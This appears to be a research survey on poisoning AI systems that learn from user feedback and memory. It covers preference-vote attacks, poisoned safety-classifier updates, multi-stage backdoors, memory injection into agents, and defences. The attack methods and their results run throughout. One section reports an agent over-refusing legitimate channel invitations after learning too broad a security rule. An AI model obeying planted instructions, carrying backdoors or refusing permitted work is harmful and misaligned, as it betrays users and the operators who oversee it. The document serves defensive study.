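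A group's share of the ratings can be much larger than its share of the users, because most people rarely rate anything. Suppose honest users rate one answer in 100 while attackers rate every answer they get. Attackers who receive only 0.1% of all answers then supply about 9% of the ratings. A company that tunes its own assistant on a few thousand customer ratings is also easier to attack. One person could submit 200 ratings in an afternoon, or 200 people could submit one each if the company limits how much any account can contribute.

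Hillel and colleagues also found that the attack could still work with a smaller share of poisoned data. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 1%, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time. The test was easy for the attacker, since the model chose the false headline 34% of the time without any poison. The result is also weak evidence about products with millions of ratings, where 100 votes would be a share a hundred or a thousand times smaller.

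### A safety filter that learns to block harmless requests

Many companies run a classifier in front of their language model to block dangerous requests. Rapid Response is a method for updating such a classifier quickly. When a new jailbreak gets through, a second language model writes variants of it. The company then retrains the classifier on these variants, labelled unsafe, and on ordinary requests, labelled safe. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted the method for its safeguards. Rapid Response is an unusual kind of learning from users because the unsafe examples derive from the attempts of people who are trying to break the system.

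Huang and colleagues hid instructions inside working jailbreaks. The model that was supposed to write variants of these jailbreaks followed the instructions and wrote harmless questions instead, which entered a classifier's training data as examples of unsafe requests. The classifier then learned to block similar questions.

The experiment started with 900 reported jailbreaks, which the second model expanded into 3,000 variants. Adding 3,000 ordinary requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations brought the training set to 6,000 examples. Each report produced 3.3 variants on average, so 18 poisoned reports produced about 60 examples, or 1% of the total. That figure is an upper limit on the poisoned share, because the second model sometimes did not follow the hidden instructions.

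Huang and colleagues retrained Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, on data poisoned at this rate. When retrained on unpoisoned data, the classifier blocked almost no harmless requests of the kinds in this table.

| What the attacker targeted | Harmless requests blocked on the target | Harmless requests blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0% to 23% in four other formats |
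| Questions in JSON, a data format that programs use | 100% | 0% to 8% in four other formats |
| Questions about professional law | 98% | 8% to 28% in international law, 0% to 10% in unrelated subjects |
| Requests that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% of requests that mention Claude |

Some subjects were harder to target. The attack blocked 73% of questions about machine learning and 47% of those about school biology. When aimed at econometrics, it also blocked many questions in related subjects.

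The attack on requests that mention ChatGPT stayed narrow because Huang and colleagues took the harmless requests from the same collection as the safe examples and added "ChatGPT" to them. The name was then the only consistent difference between the two groups, so the classifier learned to react to it. When the harmless requests came from elsewhere, the classifier also blocked 48% of requests that mentioned Claude.

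Another version of the attack targeted users' requests in general. According to the paper's text, the classifier blocked up to 88% of harmless requests when 1% of the data was poisoned, but a figure caption gives 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned. The unpoisoned classifier blocked 0.8% to 3.2%.

Even at the lower figures, the filter could make a product unusable without any change to the model behind it. The coding assistant from the first section, which gives good answers 80% of the time, saves its user one minute per request on average. If a filter blocks half of the requests, that saving disappears once each refusal wastes a minute. If the filter blocks 88%, the saving disappears once each refusal wastes about eight seconds.

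A pre-release test would catch the general attack if it included ordinary requests. Huang and colleagues decided when to stop training by how well the classifier caught jailbreaks, and a test that contains only attacks can't reveal that harmless requests are being blocked. The attack on legal questions might pass even a test that includes ordinary requests. If 1% of those requests concern law, blocking nearly all the legal ones raises the overall false alarm rate by only about one percentage point.

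The company was retraining the classifier because new jailbreaks were getting through. If it stops the update, they will keep getting through until it can release a clean version.

The attack depends heavily on the hidden instructions. When Huang and colleagues left them out and only worked the target name into jailbreaks, the classifier blocked just 6% to 9.5% of harmless requests that mentioned the name. When a model that Meta had hardened against such instructions wrote the variants, the false positive rate on legal questions fell from 98% to 0%. A separate language model that screened incoming reports missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones, so an attacker would need to submit about 175 poisoned reports to get 18 through. But Huang and colleagues wrote their hidden instructions by hand and did not adapt them to these defences, so a determined attacker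 would probably do better.

The paper also shows that poisoning the same pipeline can make the classifier miss real attacks.

### Poison in more than one stage of training

Companies usually train a chatbot first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then with preference tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an attacker poisons both stages. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that ended with a certain phrase. Although this is an integrity attack, the study shows how a later round of training affects poison from an earlier one.

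Poison in the first stage looked harmless by the end. Poisoning 2% of the examples that taught the model to refuse was enough to make the backdoor work over 90% of the time, but clean preference tuning then brought the rate close to zero. The backdoor had not gone, however. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, these were the success rates after DPO:

| Refusal examples poisoned in the first stage | Preference pairs poisoned in the second stage | Backdoor success |
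|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed amount of poisoned data between the two stages works better than using it all in one. The comparison is a little imprecise because it adds percentages of two different datasets. In the first stage, 0.5% is only about 22 of 4,500 refusal examples. Still, the second stage clearly needed less poisoned data when the first had prepared the model.

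Under RLHF with a reward model, poisoning the first stage and reversing 5% of the preferences each had almost no effect alone, but together they made the backdoor work in the larger models. Testing each stage separately would have suggested that both were safe, which the paper calls the "single-attacker illusion".

The two attacks have to follow one plan. When Sanderson and colleagues gave them different trigger phrases, as if two groups had acted independently, neither attack strengthened the other, and the later poison dominated. A stage of clean DPO between the attacks also helped the defender, because it suppressed the backdoor and poisoning the reward model afterward could not revive it.

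This matters for a system that never stops learning, because each update prepares the model for the next. Clean updates between poisoned ones should weaken an attack, but a group that contributes to every update leaves no clean ones. A company can avoid false votes by rewarding the model only for results that a program can check, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. Sanderson and colleagues note that this leaves an attacker no preference labels to poison. But the model then no longer learns what its users like, which is what a pipeline such as Cursor's is meant to teach it.

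### The number of poisoned examples or their share

Having more users makes a product safer only if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their absolute number. In that case, attackers need to submit more poisoned examples as honest users contribute more data.

The best evidence for how many poisoned documents an attack needs comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Larger models trained on more text, from 6 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of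 the training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

One reason is that a rare trigger almost never appears in honest data. The 250 documents are a tiny share of all the text but nearly all of the text that contains the trigger, so the clean documents don't counteract them. The false reports about a single phrase in the Gmail example worked for the same reason. Honest examples would work against an attack on something common, such as how to write a loop in Python.

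Later experiments show that a fixed number of poisoned documents is not always enough. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor in the agentic behaviour of a model with 4 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts after all later training stages, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4%. If the poisoning rates are shares of tokens, 0.0005% is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The two results are compatible because Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic later training, and found that more clean training could weaken them.

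Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of requests that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

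Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone leave it unclear what the German tendency goes with. It could go with the task of writing numbers or with the name Michael, and training favours the task because it is the more prominent feature. The clean lists involve the same task without the tendency, so only the name is left to explain it. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model, in which the strength of the learned behaviour is

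L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with clean examples of exactly the same kind (q = 1), the formula gives:

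| Poisoned examples | No clean examples | 1,000 clean examples | 100,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| 500 | 3% | 18% | 25% |
| 5,000 | 3% | 37% | 76% |

The number of poisoned examples limits how effective the attack can be, and clean data of the same kind helps it approach that limit. The real experiments showed the same minimum, with the model needing about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to learn the behaviour. Adding more clean data eventually weakened the attack, once the model saw fewer than one poisoned example per training step on average.

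Users of one product tend to make similar requests, so honest feedback could supply this kind of contrast. An operator who isolated a suspicious batch and trained a test model on it alone might find nothing wrong. However, the experiments fine-tuned only small models, and general instruction data did not produce the effect in the test with German.

The share of poisoned data matters more when the attacker wants to change behaviour that honest data covers well. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data did not produce a backdoor that worked for all harmful requests. By contrast, the benchmark *PoisonForge* (2026) uses only 10 poisoned examples to change what a model writes in one kind of task. In one test, these examples mentioned seven different years, and the models then inserted an average of 39 different years,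 so they had learned a general pattern rather than just copying the examples.

The success of an attack on one narrow part of a model's behavior therefore depends mostly on how many votes the attackers cast, so an operator can't rely on a large user base for protection. Attackers who want to damage the model's behavior as a whole have to compete with all the honest users.

### Whether votes could ruin a whole model

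Most of these attacks left the model's general abilities intact. Souly and colleagues found little change on standard tests, as did Hillel and colleagues. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which describes an attack on models that reason in steps before answering, reports success rates above 80% with 2% of the data poisoned, without substantially lowering scores on general benchmarks.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the attacks were not designed to cause such damage. The experiments did not test what could happen if attackers cast 10% of the votes, all to make the answers worse.

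Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage directly, but in a model's initial training on text rather than in training on votes. They corrupted a share ε of the text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. A standard argument suggests that small shares should do very little damage. Near the best weights, the error is almost flat, like the bottom of a bowl. The poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and the error rises with the square of that distance, so a tenth of the poison should do a hundredth of the damage.

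The trained models did not follow this rule. The damage was roughly

C·εᵃ,

with an exponent a that was not a whole number and that changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues then solved a simplified model in which much of the useful information sits in rare, extreme examples. There the exponent can be as low as 0.5 or lower, depending on how common the extremes are. At 0.5, a tenth of the poison would still do nearly a third of the damage. If that carries over to real systems, small shares of poison are more harmful than the standard argument implies. But Halder and colleagues needed larger shares than studies of backdoors use, and they did not measure when a model became unusable.

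An attacker could instead reinforce an unhelpful habit the model already has, such as refusing, giving very short answers or asking needless questions. The results on insecure code suggest that votes are effective for this, and the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back an update may have been a similar case without an attacker. Refusals may be hard to sustain, though. In *Watch your steps* (2025), an attacker prepares a model so that later fine-tuning will make it refuse harmless requests. Some datasets triggered the refusals, but a common set of instructions and answers did not, because it taught the model to answer. Honest upvotes for useful answers should also counteract refusals.

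Damage to the whole model is also the easiest kind to detect. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that attacks degrading a model's abilities are relatively easy to detect with benchmarks and performance monitoring. That is reasonable for a general decline, but less so for a filter that blocks only legal questions.

A patient group might try to ruin a model one topic at a time. Clarke and colleagues trained five backdoors into one model at once, each with its own name and language, so separate attacks don't necessarily interfere with each other. The coding assistant with 80% good answers stops being worth using at 70%, so an attacker has to spoil one good answer in eight. If 50 topics accounted for those answers and each took 200 votes, the campaign would need 10,000 votes. The real number would probably be much higher, because 200 votes in *LLM Hypnosis* changed the model's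 preference on a single point rather than ruining a whole topic.

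## Experiments on agents that learn by writing to memory

A single interaction can change an agent that learns by writing to memory, whereas attacks on preference tuning needed hundreds of votes. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a mailbox or a database, to carry out tasks. It can learn without changing its weights by storing notes and reading them in later tasks, as Cursor's Bugbot does with its rules.

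### How a stored note changes an agent's behaviour

After a task, the agent or a separate program writes to memory, for example a fact about the user, a worked solution or a general rule. When a new request arrives, the system ranks the stored entries by relevance, usually by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The system then adds the few most relevant entries to the text the model reads before answering.

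This ranking measures similarity and ignores whether an entry is true. A planted entry therefore competes only with entries that resemble the same request, however large the memory is. Suppose a memory holds 100,000 entries and the system retrieves five for each request. If five planted entries match questions about one topic better than any honest entry does, the model retrieves only planted entries when someone asks about that topic, even though they make up just 0.005% of the memory.

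Planted text can affect a later task only if the memory system stores and retrieves it and the agent acts on it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured each of these steps for five open-source memory systems. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 93 series of 3 to 35 tasks, such as managing a calendar or paying bills. The researchers added one malicious instruction to something the agent read during the first task. Each later task began with a blank conversation plus whatever the memory system retrieved.

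| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the instruction | Later tasks in which it retrieved the instruction | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | The same, after the attacker had refined the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

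Mem0 often didn't store the instruction, probably because it uses a language model to extract facts and discards the rest. Graphiti stored nearly everything but retrieved only short statements about how things are related, which often omitted the instruction.

In longer series of up to 60 tasks, the effect faded in four of the systems. It did not fade in Letta, which shows the agent a core set of notes in every session. More than 30 tasks after the entry was planted, the agent with Letta still obeyed it in about 15% of tasks. The planted entry had much less effect when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The agent then never obeyed it with Letta, and obeyed it in at most 5.3% of later tasks with the other systems.

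### Private memory

Many assistants keep a separate memory for each user, so a planted entry harms only that user. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tried to make assistants save false notes about a user by hiding instructions in documents the user might ask them to read. When the note concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, GPT-5.5 saved it in 99.8% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When it was meant to change what an agent did with its tools, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%.

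The assistant retrieved the notes about preferences and beliefs in 90% to 95% of later conversations on a related subject, but in only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. With all the steps combined, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of unrelated ones. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise needed only one interaction to plant an entry, and its attack did not affect unrelated queries.

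To ruin a whole service this way, a group would have to get a poisoned document to each user. A popular web page could reach many of them, but each false note would still affect only a narrow range of requests.

### Memory that many users share

In a shared memory, one user's entries can affect everyone's answers. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on agents for shopping, hospital records and exam questions, each with one memory for all its users. The attacker could only send queries. One aim was to make the hospital records agent look up the wrong patient.

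The attacker first asks an ordinary question about the victim and adds a false explanation of why the agent should use another patient's record. The agent follows the explanation and stores the question with its own reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the explanation, and the agent supplies the missing reasoning by imitating its earlier memory entries. Eventually the memory contains an ordinary question followed by wrong reasoning, and the agent readily retrieves that entry when someone else asks about the victim.

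For each target, the attacker used 10 or 15 questions, mixed with 30 or 50 queries from honest users. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the intended record, and 76.8% of later queries about the target led to the wrong reasoning. But these memories were very small, and in one hospital database the success rate fell from 69% to 31% when honest queries rose from 25 to 100, though in the shopping agent it hardly fell. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the conditions behind such results as idealised.

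The shopping and hospital agents performed about as well as before on other tasks, but the exam agent's score on unrelated questions fell by 10 percentage points, though this was measured on only ten test questions per target. Dong and colleagues think that poisoned records had displaced useful examples. If so, a group could worsen an agent's general performance by filling its memory with records that resemble common requests.

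Dong and colleagues also point out that several attackers working together could get around a limit on queries per account, but they did not test this. In their experiments, when an earlier attack with a different target had already poisoned the memory, the second attack's success rate fell from 87% to 70% in one hospital database and from 50% to 30% in another. Attackers who don't coordinate may therefore make each other's attacks less effective.

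It is unclear how many public products have a shared memory of this kind. Dong and colleagues give ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example, but that setting controls whether OpenAI may train on a user's conversations.

In SkillClaw, a research system, a language model reads sessions from many users and turns them into skills, which are written instructions that the system distributes to everyone's agents. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mixed 3 sessions from an attacker with 27 clean ones. In each of the attacker's sessions, an ordinary spreadsheet task seemed to succeed because of an added harmful step, such as sending out confidential data or deleting source files. Across 600 trials with six models writing the skills, the harmful step appeared in 91% of the new versions of the skills.

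The number of poisoned sessions mattered more than their share of the batch. In batches of 30 sessions, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one poisoned session, 21 with two and all 25 with three. With three poisoned sessions in a batch of 100, it still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials. A system that learns from experience should ignore a single odd session and learn from recurring patterns, but a few accounts are enough to create one.

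This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a coordinated attack on shared memory, and Chen and colleagues explicitly allow for Sybil accounts. But they only checked whether the harmful step appeared in the skill's text and never had an agent carry it out. They also switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks. On ordinary spreadsheet tasks, a model with a poisoned skill scored slightly better than one with no skill (20% versus 18%), so this attack did not make the system useless.

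### When memory does more harm than good

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to making an agent unusable. The attack targets agents that reflect on past cases and write general rules from them. The attacker submits ten cases. Most describe an unusual problem, a method that is right for it, and a disaster that followed when someone used the ordinary method. The agent then adopts the unusual method as a rule for everything. After a set of medical cases, for example, one agent wrote a rule to always prefer the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences. It then diagnosed dengue fever in a patient whose joint pain pointed to chikungunya, because dengue is more often fatal.

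These are the percentages of questions that the agents answered correctly:

| Agent and subject | No memory | Memory from honest cases | Memory from the attacker's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent with GPT-4o, mathematics | 83 | 91 | 40 |
| Simple agent with GPT-4o, medicine | 84 | 87 | 43 |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, mathematics | 96 | 99 | 29 |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, medicine | 92 | 93 | 69 |

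In every row, users would have been better off with an agent that had no memory. The damage also lasted. In a test on tasks that require tools, the poisoned rule made the agent take needless extra steps, and the attack still affected 72% of tasks after 50 more harmless queries.

Wang and colleagues assume that the agent's rules apply to all its users, but they did not simulate a busy service. The attack was weak when the attacker's cases were a small part of the batch that the agent reflected on, and strongest when the batch contained nothing else. An attacker could get around this by having many cases submitted at about the same time. For example, a service might receive 100 interactions an hour, with its agent reflecting after every ten. If 90 people each submitted one case within the same six minutes, they would supply about 90% of several batches in a row, but less than 4% of that day's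 interactions.

An agent can also start refusing one kind of legitimate request after learning too broad a rule from a real attack. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) studies attacks on an agent and writes security rules to prevent them. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, hid an instruction in content that the agent read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly recognised the attack. But SED wrote a rule so broad that the agent also refused legitimate requests to invite people or add them to channels. After this one attack, the agent completed 18 of 50 such requests, compared with 50 of 50 before. Its performance on unrelated tasks did not drop, and it resisted the original attack.

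Later honest use brought the success rate back to about 60–65%, but SED never deleted the rule. Further poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule, so extra attackers would have added nothing. Noor and Jiang also tried to crowd a useful rule out of retrieval by adding more memories, but failed because the useful rule remained the most relevant. The main attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction, and three other models (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3) did not obey it.

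No published experiment seems to have tested whether a coordinated group can make an agent with shared memory useless for everyone. Such a test would pool sessions as Chen and colleagues did, measure accuracy as Wang and colleagues did, and include many honest users. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, has categories for both shared organisational memory and loss of availability, so researchers already recognise both parts of the problem.

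### Memory compared with weights

A poisoned vote has no effect until the next training run, which averages it with everyone else's votes, but a planted memory can affect the next request. The model may read that memory alongside only a handful of other entries. An agent's memory may also change after every task, usually without the checks that new weights can go through before release.

Like Bugbot's rules, memory entries are easier to repair than weights, because an operator can delete them one by one. The operator can also switch off the whole memory, which is not possible with poisoned weights. Switching it off would have raised the simple agent's accuracy in mathematics from 40% to 83%.

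But an agent that retrieves a planted entry may write its content back into memory in new words. In the A-MEM runs of Yang and colleagues, 40% of the retrievals that returned poison included entries the agent had written or changed after the original planting. The figure was 63% when the attacker had refined the wording. Deleting only the original would have left these copies in place, and deleting the attacker's ten cases would not remove a rule the agent had already drawn from them. To remove all the poison, an operator needs a record of which entries led to which others. The security company Forcepoint proposes storing every memory with its source and a risk score, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*.

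### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to give each user a separate memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this stops an agent from disclosing one user's entries to another. It should also stop one user from poisoning another's answers, but users no longer benefit from each other's experience.

An operator who wants shared learning can check entries before the system stores them. Noor and Jiang built a kind of release gate for memory. When SED proposes a rule, a language model invents eight legitimate requests of the same general kind. If the rule would block them, or if its wording is too broad, the gate has SED narrow it. In a second set of runs, the gate raised the success rate on legitimate requests from 52% to 88%, and the agent still resisted the original attack. Showing SED a similar but harmless case instead raised the rate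 to 82%. With a different model as the agent, the rate rose from 44% to 60% with the gate and to 72% with the harmless case.

Wang and colleagues had the agent search for counterexamples before it adopted a rule, which cut the share of mathematics questions that the attack affected from 59% to 37%. Having several agents debate the rule cut it to 29%, but the agent was still vulnerable with either check.

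Filters that look for suspicious text have trouble separating attacks from ordinary use. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any query that might be risky. On one hospital database, it caught 123 of 135 attack queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. A more specific instruction caught 131 of the attack queries on that database but none of those against the shopping agent. Warnings in an assistant's standing instructions can work until attackers adapt to them. In one test by Pulipaka and colleagues, such a warning cut the rate at which the model Kimi-K2.6 saved false notes from 95% to 6%, but a revised attack raised it to 65%. With the warning in place, the assistants still saved what users asked them to remember.

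Another approach is to suppress suspicious entries already in memory. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) reports that its method, DREAM, reduced the success of backdoor attacks by more than 95% while the agent stayed useful.

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the side effects of four defences when nobody is attacking, using 255 questions about five long conversations. One defence used a language model to screen each message before storing it, which blocked 0.4% of messages and used 1.5% more tokens. Another judged each memory when it was retrieved, which used 3% more tokens and withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. A blind audit of 50 withheld memories found a good reason to withhold only two. Neither defence measurably lowered accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

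A third defence in the same study was designed to block anything that did not come from the user. It had no side effects because it never blocked anything, but it also wouldn't block an attacker who is a user. For shared memory, Chen and colleagues therefore used a filter that accepts a lesson only if at least three users whose sessions do not look alike support it. The filter stopped all 25 attacks in which the poisoned sessions came from a single source, and it accepted the one genuine lesson they tried. Three people who agreed on a plan and described it in their own words could probably get past it.

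## Tests of filters that choose which users to learn from

A filter on shared memory can count how many users support a lesson. It can also check everything each user has submitted and exclude users who seem hostile. Researchers at Meta tested the second approach in 2022, when the company was about to collect the public's conversations with a new chatbot.

### Helpers and trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, such as insults. Simulated users supplied the messages and the labels. "Helpers" labelled everything correctly, while "trolls" flipped 80% of their labels. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. When half the users were trolls, ordinary training gave an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when everyone was a helper.

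The simplest filter judges single examples. It splits the training data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses that model to check the labels in the part it left out. It then removes every example on which the model and the user disagree. This can work even when half the users are trolls, because only 40% of all the labels are wrong and the model still leans the right way. (With a majority of wrong labels it would lean the wrong way, much as the running average did under a hostile majority.)

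A filter can use the same check to judge users, by counting how often each one disagrees with the model and removing everything from those who disagree too often. This throws away the trolls' correct labels too. A third filter combines the two methods, removing the worst users completely and only the suspicious examples from everyone else. A fourth gives each example x a score:

score(x) = α·f(x) + (1 − α)·g(x).

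Here f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g(x) is the average of f over the same user's other examples, and α sets their relative weight. The filter removes examples that score below a threshold. Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5, and the model is undecided about a label, so f is 0.5. The filter keeps the example if g is 0.9, which gives a score of 0.7, but removes it if g is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.4.

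These are the error rates, in percent, when half the users were hostile:

| What the hostile users did | No filter | Judging examples | Judging users | Both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped 80% of their labels | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 15 |
| Marked everything safe | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Marked everything unsafe | 22 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 21 |
| Sent only unsafe messages, marked safe | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 30 |

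The combined filter was the best of these in every row of the table, though it was not very precise. Against trolls who flipped labels, it removed 83% of the bad examples, but nearly half of the examples it removed were good. A filter given the exact list of wrong labels would have reduced the error to 8%.

In the last row of the table, every filter did worse than no filter. This may be because most of the unsafe messages in the training set were labelled "safe": roughly 100 out of 110, if a tenth of the helpers' 100 messages are unsafe, as in the collection they came from. A model trained on this data learns to label unsafe messages "safe", as the trolls do. The filter then removes the helpers' correct "unsafe" labels because they conflict with the model's. The filter that judged single examples caught only 12% of the hostile ones, and 71% of what it removed was good data. The trolls also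 chose unsafe messages without obvious swear words, and Ju and colleagues point out that the training data had no correctly labelled messages of that kind.

It is harder to explain why judging users led to the highest error rate, since that filter removed no good examples and caught 63% of the hostile ones. One possible cause is the validation set of 24 messages, which determined when training stopped and probably came from the same mix of users. A model that called everything safe would have matched about 23 of those 24 labels.

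### What the public sent to BlenderBot 3

Meta put the chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for continual learning in which the model would train on successive large batches of conversations rather than after each one.

Paid reviewers judged 31% of a sample of users' messages to be of poor quality, for example because they were off topic or made no sense. They found 42% of those poor messages, or about 13% of the whole sample, rude or inappropriate. Ju and colleagues tried to pick out the poor messages automatically in a test on 527 messages from 81 conversations, and did better when they also considered the user's other messages. But poor messages are not necessarily hostile, since a bored user may type nonsense without trying to damage the chatbot.

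A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, applied a user filter to real votes. They had 94,428 thumbs up and thumbs down from BlenderBot 3's users and trained a reward model to predict whether a message was good. It was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users who disagreed too often with the model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 judgements from paid reviewers instead raised it to 88.8%. So about a quarter as many trusted labels helped six times as much as the filter did. (The comparison favours the reviewers somewhat, because reviewers also supplied the correct answers for the test.)

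The same data suggests that abusive users may still vote honestly. Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic based on their conversations. In those conversations, reviewers approved of 81% of the chatbot messages that users had liked, compared with 77% of those that nobody had rated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. A like from an abusive user was therefore less informative, but it still carried some information. A filter that dropped everyone who swore at the chatbot would lose these votes, and it would miss a polite group that voted dishonestly.

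### The same attack from ten accounts or a thousand

All these filters rely on hostile users misbehaving repeatedly under one identity. Ju and colleagues gave every simulated troll about ten examples, most of them bad in the main test, and did not test spreading the bad examples across more trolls.

Suppose a group wants to cast 1,000 bad votes, and each of its accounts also casts ten honest votes as cover. The filter's model disagrees with every bad vote and with 10% of honest ones. It gives bad votes an f of 0.1 and honest votes an average f of 0.8. Suppose also that α is 0.5.

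| Accounts | Bad votes per account | Account's votes that disagree with the model | Honest users with as many disagreements | Score of a bad vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 92% | Practically none | 0.13 |
| 100 | 10 | 55% | Fewer than one in a million | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 18% | 30% | 0.45 |

With ten or a hundred accounts, the filter can remove the whole group while removing few other users. With a thousand, each account typically has two disagreements in eleven votes, but so do 30% of honest users who vote that often, so the filter can't remove the group without removing those users too.

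The score also helps the group. Judged alone, a bad vote would score 0.1. Ten honest votes from the same account raise that to 0.45, so considering the user's record makes the bad vote seem more trustworthy. A group of a thousand people has to cast 10,000 extra votes to do this, but that is only ten per person.

### Caps and the price of an account

An operator can also limit how much any one user contributes, without working out who is hostile. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples per user, or giving each further example less weight, and applying similar limits to IP addresses. With a cap of five votes per user, the ten accounts in the example above could cast only 50 of their 1,000 bad votes, but the thousand accounts could still cast all of theirs.

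A cap on votes per user can increase the attackers' share. Suppose 10,000 honest users cast 50 votes each, and 1,000 hostile accounts cast five each. The hostile accounts supply 1% of the votes. If the operator caps everyone at five, honest users lose nine tenths of their votes and the attackers lose none, so the hostile share rises to 9%. Under a strict cap, a group's influence depends on how many accounts it has, so the operator has to make accounts hard to get.

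*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for this. The 2025 paper is about Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers is better. If an attack needs N actions and each account can perform m of them before the site blocks it, the attack costs

(N/m) × (price of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (one-off costs),

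with N/m rounded up. In simulations, raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. It also took 206,000 requests, since most requests brought up other models. If the site allowed 100 requests per account, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts. At an invented price of $1 each, those would cost about $2,000. Without any defences, one account would be enough, and the main expense would be about $440 to build a tool that recognises which model wrote an answer.

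Requiring a login linked to a phone number or an existing social media profile makes accounts more expensive for attackers, and honest users usually have these already. Checks for automated visitors are less reliable. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that in October 2024, researchers sent 100 requests to Chatbot Arena with a program that got past both of its bot checks.

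These defenses do little against an attacker who uses real people. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concedes that stopping a well-funded attacker would be almost unfeasible, because the attacker could hire many people to vote.

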